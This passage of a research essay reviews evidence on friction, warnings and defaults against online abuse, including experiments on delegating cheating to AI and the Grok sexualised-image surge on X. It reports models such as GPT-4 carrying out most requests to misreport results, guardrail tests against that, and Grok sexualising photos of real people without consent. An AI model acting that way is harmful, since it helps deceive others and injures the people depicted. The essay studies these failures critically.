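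The remaining trial is closest to the case of the colleague's photograph. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, advertised a site that gave free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The warning, attributed to Australia's online safety regulator, stated that it is a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18. Some men also saw a short animation of a man being arrested after uploading a picture, but this made no statistically significant difference.

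| Fake site | Men in the trial | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" pornography, first trial | 419 | 73% | 48% to 62% |
| Pornography in exchange for a picture of a woman | 528 | 60% | 38% to 43% |
| "Barely legal" pornography, second trial | 474 | about 75% | 35% to 47% |

These effects are much larger than Twitter's, but the design of the trials probably explains some of the difference. The warned men had to get through an extra page, which gave them another chance to lose interest. No group saw a blank page with a "continue" button, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the interruption alone. Still, every warned group in the first trial faced an extra page and the legal warnings worked best, which is some reason to think the content mattered. In the sharing trial, men who tried to enter the site were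 also still far from uploading a picture. Some may only have been curious, and the warning may have made some fear that the site contained illegal images, whatever they meant to upload themselves.

The sharing trial also shows why counting the people who stop at a warning overstates its effect. Of the 177 men who saw the text warning, 45% went no further. But 36% of the unwarned men who reached the entry page left without clicking "enter", so many of those who stopped at the warning would have left at the entry page anyway. The warning reduced attempts to enter by 17 percentage points, from 60% to 43%.

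### What happened on real platforms

That problem affects the best-known figure from a real pornography site. In 2021 Pornhub began to warn British users who searched for terms associated with child abuse, and in March 2022 it added a simple chatbot that directed them to a counselling service. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, studied about 2.2 million sessions with at least one warning. Almost 82% of those sessions had only one, which the researchers take as a sign that people gave up.

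The warning probably stopped some people from making another flagged search. But without data from before the warning, nobody knows how many would have made only one anyway, and some of the search terms were ambiguous. The site also counted sessions instead of people, so someone who searched again in a private browsing window would have appeared as two sessions with one warning each.

The evidence about trends is somewhat better. Searches that triggered the warning fell from 0.101% of all British searches on the site in July 2021 to 0.080% in July 2022, after the chatbot arrived. In July 2023, when the site switched the chatbot off for a few weeks, the share was 0.088%. This fits the idea that the chatbot helped, though the site had also changed the wording of its warning twice in the preceding two months. Few people took up the chatbot's offer of help. It appeared about 2.8 million times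 and led to 490 recorded visits to the counselling service's website. If it deterred people, it probably did so mainly by interrupting them or making them feel watched.

A study of Google's search warnings had a better comparison group. Until February 2025, Google's warning mostly told people how to report child abuse material. The company then changed it in several countries to stress the consequences of looking for such material and to link to confidential help. In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (2026), Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, some of whom work for Google, compared nearly 700,000 search sessions in nine of these countries with about 370,000 in five countries where Google showed no warning. They used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in the countries without a warning from the change in the countries with the new one over the same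 period. They estimated that the new message reduced the share of sessions with a further search for abuse material by 3.8 percentage points, or by 5.6 points when they left out the countries outside Europe.

This is the effect of replacing one warning with another, so it could be much smaller than the effect of having a warning at all. The method assumes that the two groups of countries would otherwise have followed parallel trends. The researchers' test gave no reason to doubt this assumption for the main comparison. They dropped a further comparison, between languages within the same countries, because it failed the test. News can also easily distort such figures. In one week of the study, the arrest of a former politician in Denmark led many curious people to search Google. Only Google can see the underlying searches, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

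A 2025 experiment on the dark web tested warnings on people with less reason to fear the police. Ahmia is a search engine for sites on Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. It blocks searches for child abuse material and shows a link to an anonymous self-help programme instead. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) tested eight new messages and a neutral one over 70 days in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*. On seven of those days, the message each searcher saw was chosen at random. Each new message led more people to click for help than the neutral one did, and the most effective was that searchers were adding to the harm done to children. Over the whole campaign, people clicked for help after 15.7% of warnings, up from 8.7% before it, though a clearer page layout may account for part of the rise.

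But the share of searches that triggered a warning did not detectably fall. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate drop, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that such searches on Ahmia had already declined by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024. Since Ahmia blocked these searches throughout, the experiment compared messages and could not measure the effect of blocking. Still, the result is roughly what the perceived-risk explanation predicts, since the kind of warning that turns men away from an ordinary website may do less to deter people who have already taken steps to hide.

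In a companion survey, Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) reports that three in four people who had searched for abuse material and seen a warning said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. This is weak evidence of deterrence because it is self-reported and combines people who changed their behaviour with people who only thought about it.

### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

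WhatsApp's messages are end-to-end encrypted, so the company cannot read them or remove a false rumour by recognising its text. Instead, it slowed forwarding. According to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018), the company began testing limits on forwarding in July 2018, and in January 2019 it limited users everywhere to forwarding a message to five chats at once. In April 2020 it reduced the limit to one chat for messages that people had already forwarded many times.

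WhatsApp (2020) reported that forwarding fell by 25% worldwide after the earlier limits. Two weeks after the stricter one began, the company announced a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages (The Next Web, *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits*, 2020). Both figures come from the company alone, without a control group or a published method. The early weeks of the pandemic were also an unusual time to measure what people forward. The limits plausibly reduced forwarding a great deal, because they act directly on what the company counted. But forwarded messages include jokes and prayers, so the 70% figure does not show whether dangerous rumours fell by the same amount.

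Limits of this kind can have large effects because forwarding compounds. If every chat that receives a message passes it on to five more, the fourth round reaches 625 new chats, compared with one if each chat passes it to only one more. But people can repeat the forward by hand, and a single chat may be a group with many members, any of whom can start a new chain. Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, studied the five-chat limit using an epidemiological model and data from Brazil, India and Indonesia. They concluded that the limit could delay false stories considerably but would not stop the most contagious ones from spreading through public groups.

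A later study of real messages, *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024), also found that people could easily evade the limits. It analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public groups for political discussion in Brazil. Among duplicates of content that WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times", 59% lacked the mark. People in such groups are probably more committed to spreading political material than the average user, so the limits may work better in family chats. For an organised campaign, though, a few extra taps are trivial.

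### Defaults that protect the target

Most friction slows down a potential abuser. Defaults often act on someone else, such as the person who would receive the insult or the stranger's message. Because these defaults rely on potential victims leaving their settings unchanged, they may work even against a determined abuser.

The clearest measurements come from two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, each with 100,000 users. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports the results. In the first trial, the network hid offensive comments by default and offered a switch to show them. Users changed the setting in under 1% of the cases in which they saw the switch. This suggests very strong inertia, although many users may have been happy with the filter. Views of offensive comments fell by only 12%, because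 the system could hide a comment only after someone had reported it, and by then many people had read it. In the second trial, an algorithm scored posts and comments as soon as they appeared, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

In neither trial did the filter change how much people posted, how offensive their posts were or how often they visited, though the samples were large enough to detect very small changes. A default can thus remove almost all of an audience's exposure to abuse without making anyone less abusive. This benefits people who would otherwise have read cruel remarks about themselves, but it gives little support to the hope that a more civil-looking feed will teach civility. Behavior may have stayed the same partly because the writers didn't know their offensive posts had been hidden. Grüning and Katsaros point to an earlier study of Facebook in which people wrote fewer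 such comments after the company removed one and told them so, while silent filtering had no significant effect.

There is much less evidence on video meetings. When schools and offices moved online in spring 2020, strangers began disrupting Zoom meetings with slurs and pornography. That April, Zoom turned on passcodes and waiting rooms by default for many accounts. There seems to be no good public estimate of how much this reduced intrusions. *A First Look at Zoombombing* (Ling et al., 2021) examined about 200 posts on Twitter and the message board 4chan that asked people to disrupt particular meetings. Most came from insiders, often students who wanted strangers to invade their class. A passcode doesn't keep out an intruder who got it from a student. Some insiders even told intruders which classmates' names to use, so that the teacher would let them in from the waiting room. Passcodes should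 still stop people who guess meeting numbers, but that was apparently not how most of these attacks began. The paper recommended giving each participant a separate link, so that a single link couldn't admit a crowd.

There is also little independent evidence that default protections for teenagers work. In 2021 Instagram began making new accounts private by default for under-16s (under-18s in some countries) and restricting adults' messages to teenagers. In September 2024 it extended these protections and combined them with others as Teen Accounts, whose settings under-16s can't loosen without a parent's permission. Instagram's owner, Meta, has said that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 kept the restrictions. That figure reflects inertia and parental control, and doesn't show whether fewer adults now manage to approach children. In 2025 the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar and several campaign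 groups published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, for which testers tried 47 of Instagram's safety features and rated 64% of them ineffective or no longer available. Meta called the report misleading. The testers didn't measure rates of abuse, but they did check whether features worked as promised, and teenagers gain nothing from keeping a protection that is broken.

### How strong are defaults in general?

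Research on other subjects might help fill these gaps. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies of choices such as what to buy and whether to donate organs. On average, a default moved choices towards the preselected option by 0.68 standard deviations, a large effect for a change that leaves every option open. The effects varied widely, and they were stronger when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo.

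Published averages for the effect of nudges may be too high, because journals prefer experiments that found something. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of all kinds of nudges and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Defaults and other changes to the structure of a choice were among the most effective. Maier and colleagues replied the same year with *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*. After correcting for the disappointing results they estimated were missing from the literature, they got an average of 0.04 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero.

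The correction depends on assumptions about which studies go unpublished, and averaging pensions with cafeteria menus may not mean much anyway. For changes to the structure of a choice, Maier and colleagues found the corrected evidence inconclusive, and they accepted that some nudges might work. The increase in pension saving after British employers made enrolment automatic would be hard to dismiss, as would Nextdoor's finding that people almost never touched the switch. So some defaults are very powerful, but the published average is a poor guide to any particular one.

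The effect of defaults on pension enrolment is an especially poor guide to their effect on abuse. Workers who stay in a pension scheme by default often have no strong view about pensions, whereas a man who wants to humiliate a colleague will look for the setting that stands in his way. Defaults should therefore reduce harm most where the abuser cannot change them or where people can cause the harm without meaning to. If an image editor keeps pictures private by default, a careless user is less likely to expose someone to thousands of strangers, but a vindictive user only has to press "share".

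### Whom friction stops

The Twitter trial suggests that friction can stop habitual offenders as well as occasional ones. The 8% of users who wrote five or more qualifying replies during the six weeks accounted for about a third of all such replies. When these users saw their first prompt, they cancelled 11% of their replies, the same share as people who saw only one prompt in the whole trial. Someone can be rude every day and still be acting on impulse each time, so how often a person offends matters less here than whether he planned to do it.

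Friction seems to work on people who are angry, curious or unsure whether something is allowed, and whose desire to do it doesn't outlast an interruption. This would explain why a single click can have a much larger effect than the time it takes would suggest. It also fits the men who left the fake pornography site after reading that its contents might be illegal, and the Reddit users who abandoned posts that broke the rules.

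Friction has less effect on people with a plan. In Prichard's sharing trial, about 79% of the men who continued past a warning then tried to enter the site, compared with 64% of the unwarned men who reached the same page, because the warning had already filtered out the less committed. On Pornhub, warnings did not appear to affect searches for abuse material in one group of 5,637 sessions, and the more warnings a session contained, the larger the share of its searches that triggered one. The students who gave out their class's passcode could get around the barrier from the start, as can people who copy a message by hand when WhatsApp won't forward it.

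The man with the photograph of his colleague could belong to either group. If the idea came to him late at night while the editor happened to be open, a box asking whether she has agreed to the picture might stop him. If he has resented her for months, he will click through the box, and he may be willing to pay a fee or open another app. These trials don't show how many users of image editors fall into each group, or whether a person who gives up on one site goes to another.

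## How AI interfaces changed rates of cheating and image abuse

Most of the trials on friction and defaults took place on social networks and search engines, where people wrote insults or looked for pictures themselves. With an AI model, a person can ask for something and leave the work to the machine. The evidence on how this changes behaviour comes mainly from randomised experiments on cheating and from the large number of sexualised pictures that Grok made on X in the winter of 2025–26. In the experiments, participants could usually gain no more than about 25 cents by cheating. The Grok pictures affected a great many people, but there was no control group.

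### Cheating on a die roll

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test of honesty. Each participant saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. The sums are small, but other researchers have found that cheating at this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices.

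In the first study, the researchers assigned 597 Americans at random to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had to let a machine report for them, and each group instructed it differently:

- With explicit rules, participants stated which number the machine should report for each face of the die.
- With training examples, they chose one of three sets of sample reports for the machine to learn from. In one set every report was true, in another some were too high, and in the third every report was a six.
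- With a goal dial, they chose one of seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The machines were simple programs that acted on these choices. With the dial, for instance, the program changed individual rolls until the total reached a target between 35 and 60. The second study repeated the experiment with 801 people but let those in the machine groups report the rolls themselves if they preferred. The results were almost the same.

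| Who or what reported | What a cheat had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter false numbers | about 95% |
| A machine following explicit rules | State which false numbers to report | about 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Choose a dishonest set of examples | about 50% |
| A machine with a goal dial | Turn the dial away from accuracy | about 15% |

Everyone who reported their own rolls could have claimed 60 cents, so the machines did not give people a new ability to cheat. The interfaces changed how many people chose to cheat. Because participants in the first study were randomly assigned an interface, this is strong evidence against the no-influence claim, at least for small lies about money.

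The second study's figures for the machine groups are slightly weaker evidence because they cover only the people who chose to use the machine, about half of each group. Those people may have been keener to cheat than the rest. The first study avoids this problem because nobody in it had a choice.

The 15% that Köbis and colleagues counted as honest includes only people who left the dial at the accuracy end; someone who moved it a single notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. A person who set the dial at random would land on the honest position one time in seven, or about 14%, which is close to the observed share. But random choice would also put only 14% of people at the profit end. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's public summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, more than 84% of people with the dial cheated,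 and between a third and a half of those chose the profit end. That is at least 28% of the group, twice what chance would produce. The main results also held when the researchers compared the totals people asked for instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

### Why vague instructions might lead to more cheating

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that most people would like the extra money but also want to see themselves, and be seen by others, as honest. People have to spell out the lie if they write a rule telling the machine to report a six whenever the die shows a one, but if they only turn a dial towards profit, they can tell themselves that they never asked for a lie.

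In the earlier illustration of Morrow's model, an AI editor made it easier to create a fake nude but didn't change how much the man's conscience bothered him. A vague interface would reduce that conscience penalty. If so, making the task easier and making the request vaguer are separate ways to increase misuse, and a product could do both.

The order of the results fits this explanation, since people cheated more the less they had to say. Two findings fit it less well. The researchers had not expected the drop from 95% to 75% with explicit rules, because writing a false rule seems as blatant as telling the lie. Perhaps writing a rule once, before seeing the consequences, feels different from entering false numbers ten times. And when they asked participants afterwards about guilt, responsibility and fear of punishment, they found no clear pattern. They therefore have good evidence that the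 interface changed behaviour, but no direct evidence that it did so by easing people's consciences.

Another possible explanation is that some participants saw the dial's "maximize profit" position and thought the researchers would not offer it unless it was acceptable. Users often read defaults as recommendations in a similar way. The design changed what people did under either explanation, so the choice between them matters little for the no-influence claim. It matters more to designers, who should make users state what they want if the problem is vagueness, but remove the option or label it honestly if the problem is implied permission.

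Companies already sell products that people control by setting a broad goal. Köbis and colleagues mention rent-setting software, which its maker marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US government accuses the company of enabling landlords to fix prices unlawfully. A landlord using such a program would not have to tell it to collude with anyone.

### Requests in ordinary language

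People usually tell a chatbot what they want in words, so a third study tested written instructions. Each of 390 participants wrote one instruction for a person and another for a chatbot, and also reported a set of rolls without help. Participants said they had intended any cheating in only about a quarter of the instructions. GPT-4 classified 26% of the instructions as asking for cheating, and human raters classified 40% that way. Even the raters' figure is far below the 85% of people who cheated with the dial.

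Participants also didn't ask the chatbot to cheat significantly more often than they asked the person, so the experiments don't show that people become dishonest whenever they use AI. In the die-roll task, the large increases in cheating came from particular ways of controlling the AI, and ordinary written requests produced about as much cheating as explicit rules did.

This limits what the experiments can tell us about image abuse. A man who wants a fake nude of his colleague usually has to ask an editor for it, so he can't easily pretend to himself that he asked for something else. A preset with a coy name would be more like the dial. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026), two American states allege that Grok had such a preset. A user who picks such a mode can leave much of his request unstated. Nobody seems to have tested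 whether the mode led people to make pictures they would have been ashamed to request in words.

The fourth study used a task closer to ordinary life. In it, 695 people earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income, on which they paid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. This time they did want the machine to be slightly more dishonest, declaring 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for a human agent. The difference is small, but Köbis and colleagues point out that two percentage points would mean a lot of money to a tax authority.

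### Who carried out the requests

A dishonest request does no harm if the agent ignores it, so the researchers also compared how often human and AI agents complied. They recruited another 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and paid them more the closer they came to what the writer wanted. When the instructions asked for full cheating, people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In the tax task, people complied with such instructions 26% of the time and GPT-4 did so 61% of the time.

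Machines could therefore increase cheating even if people asked for it no more often than before. Suppose that 14 in every 100 people ask an agent to cheat as much as possible, roughly the share who asked the chatbot to do so in the die-roll task. At these rates, human agents would carry out about 6 of the 14 requests and GPT-4 about 13, so the number of fully dishonest reports would more than double.

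The gap in the tax task came from partial compliance. When asked to cheat fully, human and machine agents each declared all the income 35% of the time. But people declared only part of it 39% of the time, compared with 4% for the machine. Many people apparently preferred to cheat only a little.

The researchers also tested whether added instructions, often called guardrails, would stop models from cheating. They gave four models the 55 die-roll instructions whose writers had wanted full cheating. Without a guardrail, Llama 3.3 complied in 79% of cases and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 98%. The researchers then tried three guardrails: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They placed each one in the system instructions or at the end of the user's request.

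GPT-4, the oldest model, usually became honest with any of the six combinations. The other three usually kept cheating unless the request ended with the outright ban. A company can add such a ban automatically, but it would have to foresee each kind of cheating and write a rule for it. In the tax task, the models cheated less to begin with, and reminders at the end of the request also worked well on every model except Llama.

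These figures describe old models. The guardrail tests, run in December 2024 and January 2025, used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and late 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Developers have since released several generations of models, which may refuse more often or less often. The results about people should stay relevant longer, because they depend on how people respond to a dial or a blank text box.

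No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments. The tax study is a partial replication, but the same researchers ran it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) cites their findings but uses a theoretical model to analyse a different effect. In the model, delegating to AI does not change the moral cost of bad behaviour, but a moral AI agent changes which actions are possible. An AI that at first increases cooperation can eventually make cooperative people rarer and reduce demand for itself.

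Köbis and colleagues also found that when participants could choose an agent after seeing its past reports, they preferred dishonest ones, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. This suggests a company may lose some customers if its model refuses to cheat. But 74% of participants in each of the later studies said they would rather do the task themselves next time, so making self-reporting the default might prevent some cheating without upsetting most users.

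### What Grok's image editing made easy

In late 2025, X users could ask Grok to alter a picture by replying to someone's post with a line of text, and Grok's account would post the altered picture as a public reply. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reports that the company also added an "edit image" button in late December, and that many complaints about sexualised pictures of women and children soon followed.

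With this design, users did not need to save the photograph, open another program, pay or know how to retouch pictures. They could start with a photograph that a stranger had posted for other reasons. The tool published the result automatically, and the woman in the picture and her followers might see it within minutes. Other users could also see that the request had worked, so each picture advertised the tool to people who might never have thought of trying it. In the terms used earlier, the design increased both ability and invitation.

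The New York Times (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting on that date, roughly fourteen times as many. These totals include harmless pictures. Three groups tried to estimate how many were sexualised, but they counted different things.

The New York Times conservatively estimated that sexualised images of women made up at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, also counted sexualised images of men and children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH used an AI system to help classify 20,000 of the images and found that 12,995, or 65%, were sexualised. At that rate, an estimated total of 4.6 million images over eleven days would include about 3 million sexualised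 ones, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of a sample taken by the research group AI Forensics from 25 December to 1 January showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of these people appeared to be women.

Sampling error does not explain the difference between 41% and 65%. If the CCDH chose its 20,000 images at random, chance would move its figure by less than one percentage point either way. The figures depend much more on what counts as sexualised, whose pictures count and how well the software classified them. Nobody can tell from such a picture alone whether it shows a real person who objected to it, an invented person or the user who requested it. Some of the 3 million pictures presumably did not show a real person who objected, and were harmless in that respect.

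The number of sexualised images still rose sharply. The New York Times estimated that there were 1.8 million in the following nine days, almost six times the total of 311,762 earlier images, sexualised or not. Since some of the earlier images must not have been sexualised, the real increase was probably larger.

### The January restrictions

On 8 and 9 January 2026, after protests from several governments, X added friction by limiting image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January the company announced that the account would now refuse to edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, called the change "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open (Ofcom (2026)).

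AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's public images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10%. The North Carolina Department of Justice, which was pressing xAI to do more, also wrote in January that the company's measures "appear to have reduced" the number of sexualised images.

The restrictions did not end the abuse. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters tests in which Grok still sexualised pictures of people after reporters told it that those people did not consent. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that a June investigation found explicit deepfakes still on Grok's platform. This is weaker evidence about the restrictions, because a site can keep hosting old pictures after its model has stopped making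 new ones. Virginia, which sued the companies in November, alleges that people could still produce abusive images after the paywall went up.

### What caused the surge and the fall

X added the editing button on 29 December, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. On 31 December, Elon Musk drew attention to Grok's picture editing in his own posts, so The New York Times divided its count at that date. The CCDH instead links the surge to the button.

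A rough calculation suggests that both the button and Musk's posts mattered. The CCDH's total for eleven days is about 4.6 million images. If those days began with the button's launch on 29 December, subtracting the 4.4 million that The New York Times counted from 31 December leaves about 200,000 for the first two days. Subtracting those from the 311,762 leaves about 110,000 for the week before the button. By this estimate, Grok's output rose from about 16,000 images a day to 100,000 after the launch and 490,000 after Musk's posts. The 100,000 figure could be well off, because it is based on a small difference between two large, rounded totals from separate counts. It is also impossible to tell how far output would have risen after 30 December without the posts, because a new feature can take several days to catch on.

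News coverage and imitation probably added to the rise. People who read about the scandal may have tried the feature out of curiosity, and those who saw the public replies could copy them. The figures include these effects along with the button's, so they don't show how much abuse the button alone caused. The Grok episode is better evidence about the combined effect of free editing, other people's photographs, public replies and the owner's publicity.

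Even if Musk's posts were advertising, as a defender of neutrality could argue, the company still influenced how people used its tool. The tool's design also played a part, because Musk could not have prompted people to make millions of pictures through Grok's account in nine days if each one had required an hour's work.

The fall is harder to interpret because internet crazes usually fade, and this one might have faded in January whatever the company did. Countries had also begun to block Grok, as SpaceDaily notes, and regulators in several others had opened investigations, so some users may have stopped because they feared prosecution. Without a similar group of users who faced no restrictions, nobody can separate these effects from the effect of the company's restrictions.

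AI Forensics measured the share of pictures that were sexualised, which is more useful than a simple count. If people had merely lost interest in Grok, harmless and sexualised pictures might have declined together, leaving the share unchanged. The fall from half to under a tenth suggests that something affected sexualised pictures in particular. Grok may have refused those requests, as the company said it would. Alternatively, people who wanted such pictures may have lost interest faster than everyone else, or the paywall may have kept them out while subscribers with other purposes stayed. The refusals seem the most likely main cause, since they would directly reduce the number of sexualised pictures.

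The episode is weak evidence that friction reduces abuse, because the paywall came less than a week before the refusals and the fall in the share does not show how much each contributed. Counting requests as well as pictures would help. The refusals caused the fall if people kept asking for sexualised edits at the old rate and Grok turned them down, whereas the paywall caused it if they stopped asking as soon as they had to pay. X and xAI presumably have these counts but have not published them.

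AI Forensics also counted only pictures that appeared on X. People could still make pictures privately in the separate Grok app, and those would not be counted unless someone posted them. So the number of public pictures could have fallen sharply while the total number made fell less, and some users may have moved to other tools.

### Investigations and lawsuits up to December 2026

Nearly a year after the surge, the main official investigations are still open. Ofcom began its case on 12 January 2026 and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that on 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom had found a flaw in X's age checks for pornography, unrelated to the Grok reports, and X had fixed it. Ofcom has not issued a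 provisional finding against X and plans another update by the end of the year.

British law also has a gap similar to the one in the evidence. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom can't investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not cover images a chatbot makes in a private exchange. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, has opened its own investigation (CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*).

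The European Commission is examining whether X broke the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It had not reached a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, although it had built Grok into the network. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A separate European ban on AI "nudification" tools, which digitally undress people, took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will achieve much if regulators don't enforce existing ones.

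California's attorney general ordered xAI on 16 January to stop creating and distributing such images (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026)). The same week, Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued the company over sexually explicit pictures of herself (Delouya and Gold's *Mother of Elon Musk’s son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*). On 23 January other plaintiffs filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California, alleging that xAI knew the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from it (Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026)). In September the judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). The judge has not decided whether xAI is liable.

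Since 1 August, Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let people make sexualised images of others without their consent, with fines of up to $500,000. xAI tried and failed to block the law (TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026)). On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon filed separate lawsuits against SpaceX, X and the businesses that used to be called xAI. Both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about their safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026)). Because that claim concerns the companies' own conduct, Oregon could win it even if users requested every abusive picture.

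The companies blame users. In July, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). On the day Virginia and Oregon sued, X's safety team replied that its rules prohibit such images and that users had deliberately got around its safeguards, which the company had since strengthened. Some users certainly did try to get around them, but The New York Times's estimate of 1.8 million sexualised pictures in nine days, or more than two a second, is hard to explain by evasion alone.

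## Would the misuse have happened anyway?

A defender of neutrality can accept the results of all the experiments on prompts, warnings and dials and still object that each one recorded only what people did in one place. Someone who decides not to post an insult on Twitter may post it elsewhere, and someone blocked by one image editor may try another. On this view, determined people always find a tool, so design affects only where the harm happens.

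This reply combines an empirical claim with a moral one. The empirical claim is that nearly all blocked or deterred misuse moves to another tool, place or time, an effect called displacement. The moral claim is that a supplier does no wrong by serving a user whom another supplier would have served. The moral claim could be false even if every deterred user went elsewhere.

Partial displacement reduces the benefit of a design without removing it:

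misuse prevented = misuse deterred × (1 − share displaced)

In the earlier invented example, friction cut the number of fake nudes made with an image editor from 8,000 to 4,800. If people made half of the missing 3,200 with other tools instead, the friction prevented only 1,600, and total misuse fell by 20%, compared with 40% on the editor. If people made all 3,200 with other tools, the friction prevented nothing. It could even have increased misuse if the people who switched found a better tool and made more pictures than before.

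### After MrDeepfakes closed

The best evidence for near-complete displacement comes from sexual deepfakes. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, shut down and blamed the permanent loss of a "critical service provider". In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) examined what happened next on the message board 4chan and two other forums, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

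To estimate what would have happened without the law and the closure, they used a method called synthetic control. Besides the section where people share or request deepfakes, each forum has others for ordinary pornography. The researchers looked for a weighted average of those sections whose weekly activity closely matched that of the deepfake section before 28 April. With invented weights, it might be 60% of one section plus 40% of another. After that date, the same weighted average serves as an estimate of what the deepfake section would have done if nothing had happened:

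effect in a given week = actual posts − weighted average of posts in the comparison sections

A gap can also appear by chance. To check for this, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if the law and the closure had affected it, then ranked the real gap among the resulting gaps. The ranking accounts for how closely each average had matched its section beforehand.

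| Section | Average weekly gap in posts | Rank of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

No section fell significantly below its estimate, and three rose well above it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mostly moved the activity around. The 4chan result is the least certain, because ranking first of ten is weak evidence and the whole site had been offline from 14 to 25 April. The section is still clearly relevant, since 86% of the 1,000 opening posts they sampled there asked for sexual fakes, often of girlfriends, co-workers or classmates.

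The law and the closure came a week apart, so the study can't separate their effects. The law may have frightened some people off, while the closure may have sent others to new sites. On Website A, posts also began to exceed the estimate in mid-March, before either event. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users anticipated the American law or reacted to a British deadline of 16 March for websites to submit assessments of illegal content. When they reran the analysis from that date, the gap was much the same, at 763 posts a week.

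An early rise could also have had a cause unrelated to any law. If image generators were improving that spring, deepfake sections would have grown faster than sections for ordinary pornography, and the method would have included the difference in its estimate of the effect of the law and the closure.

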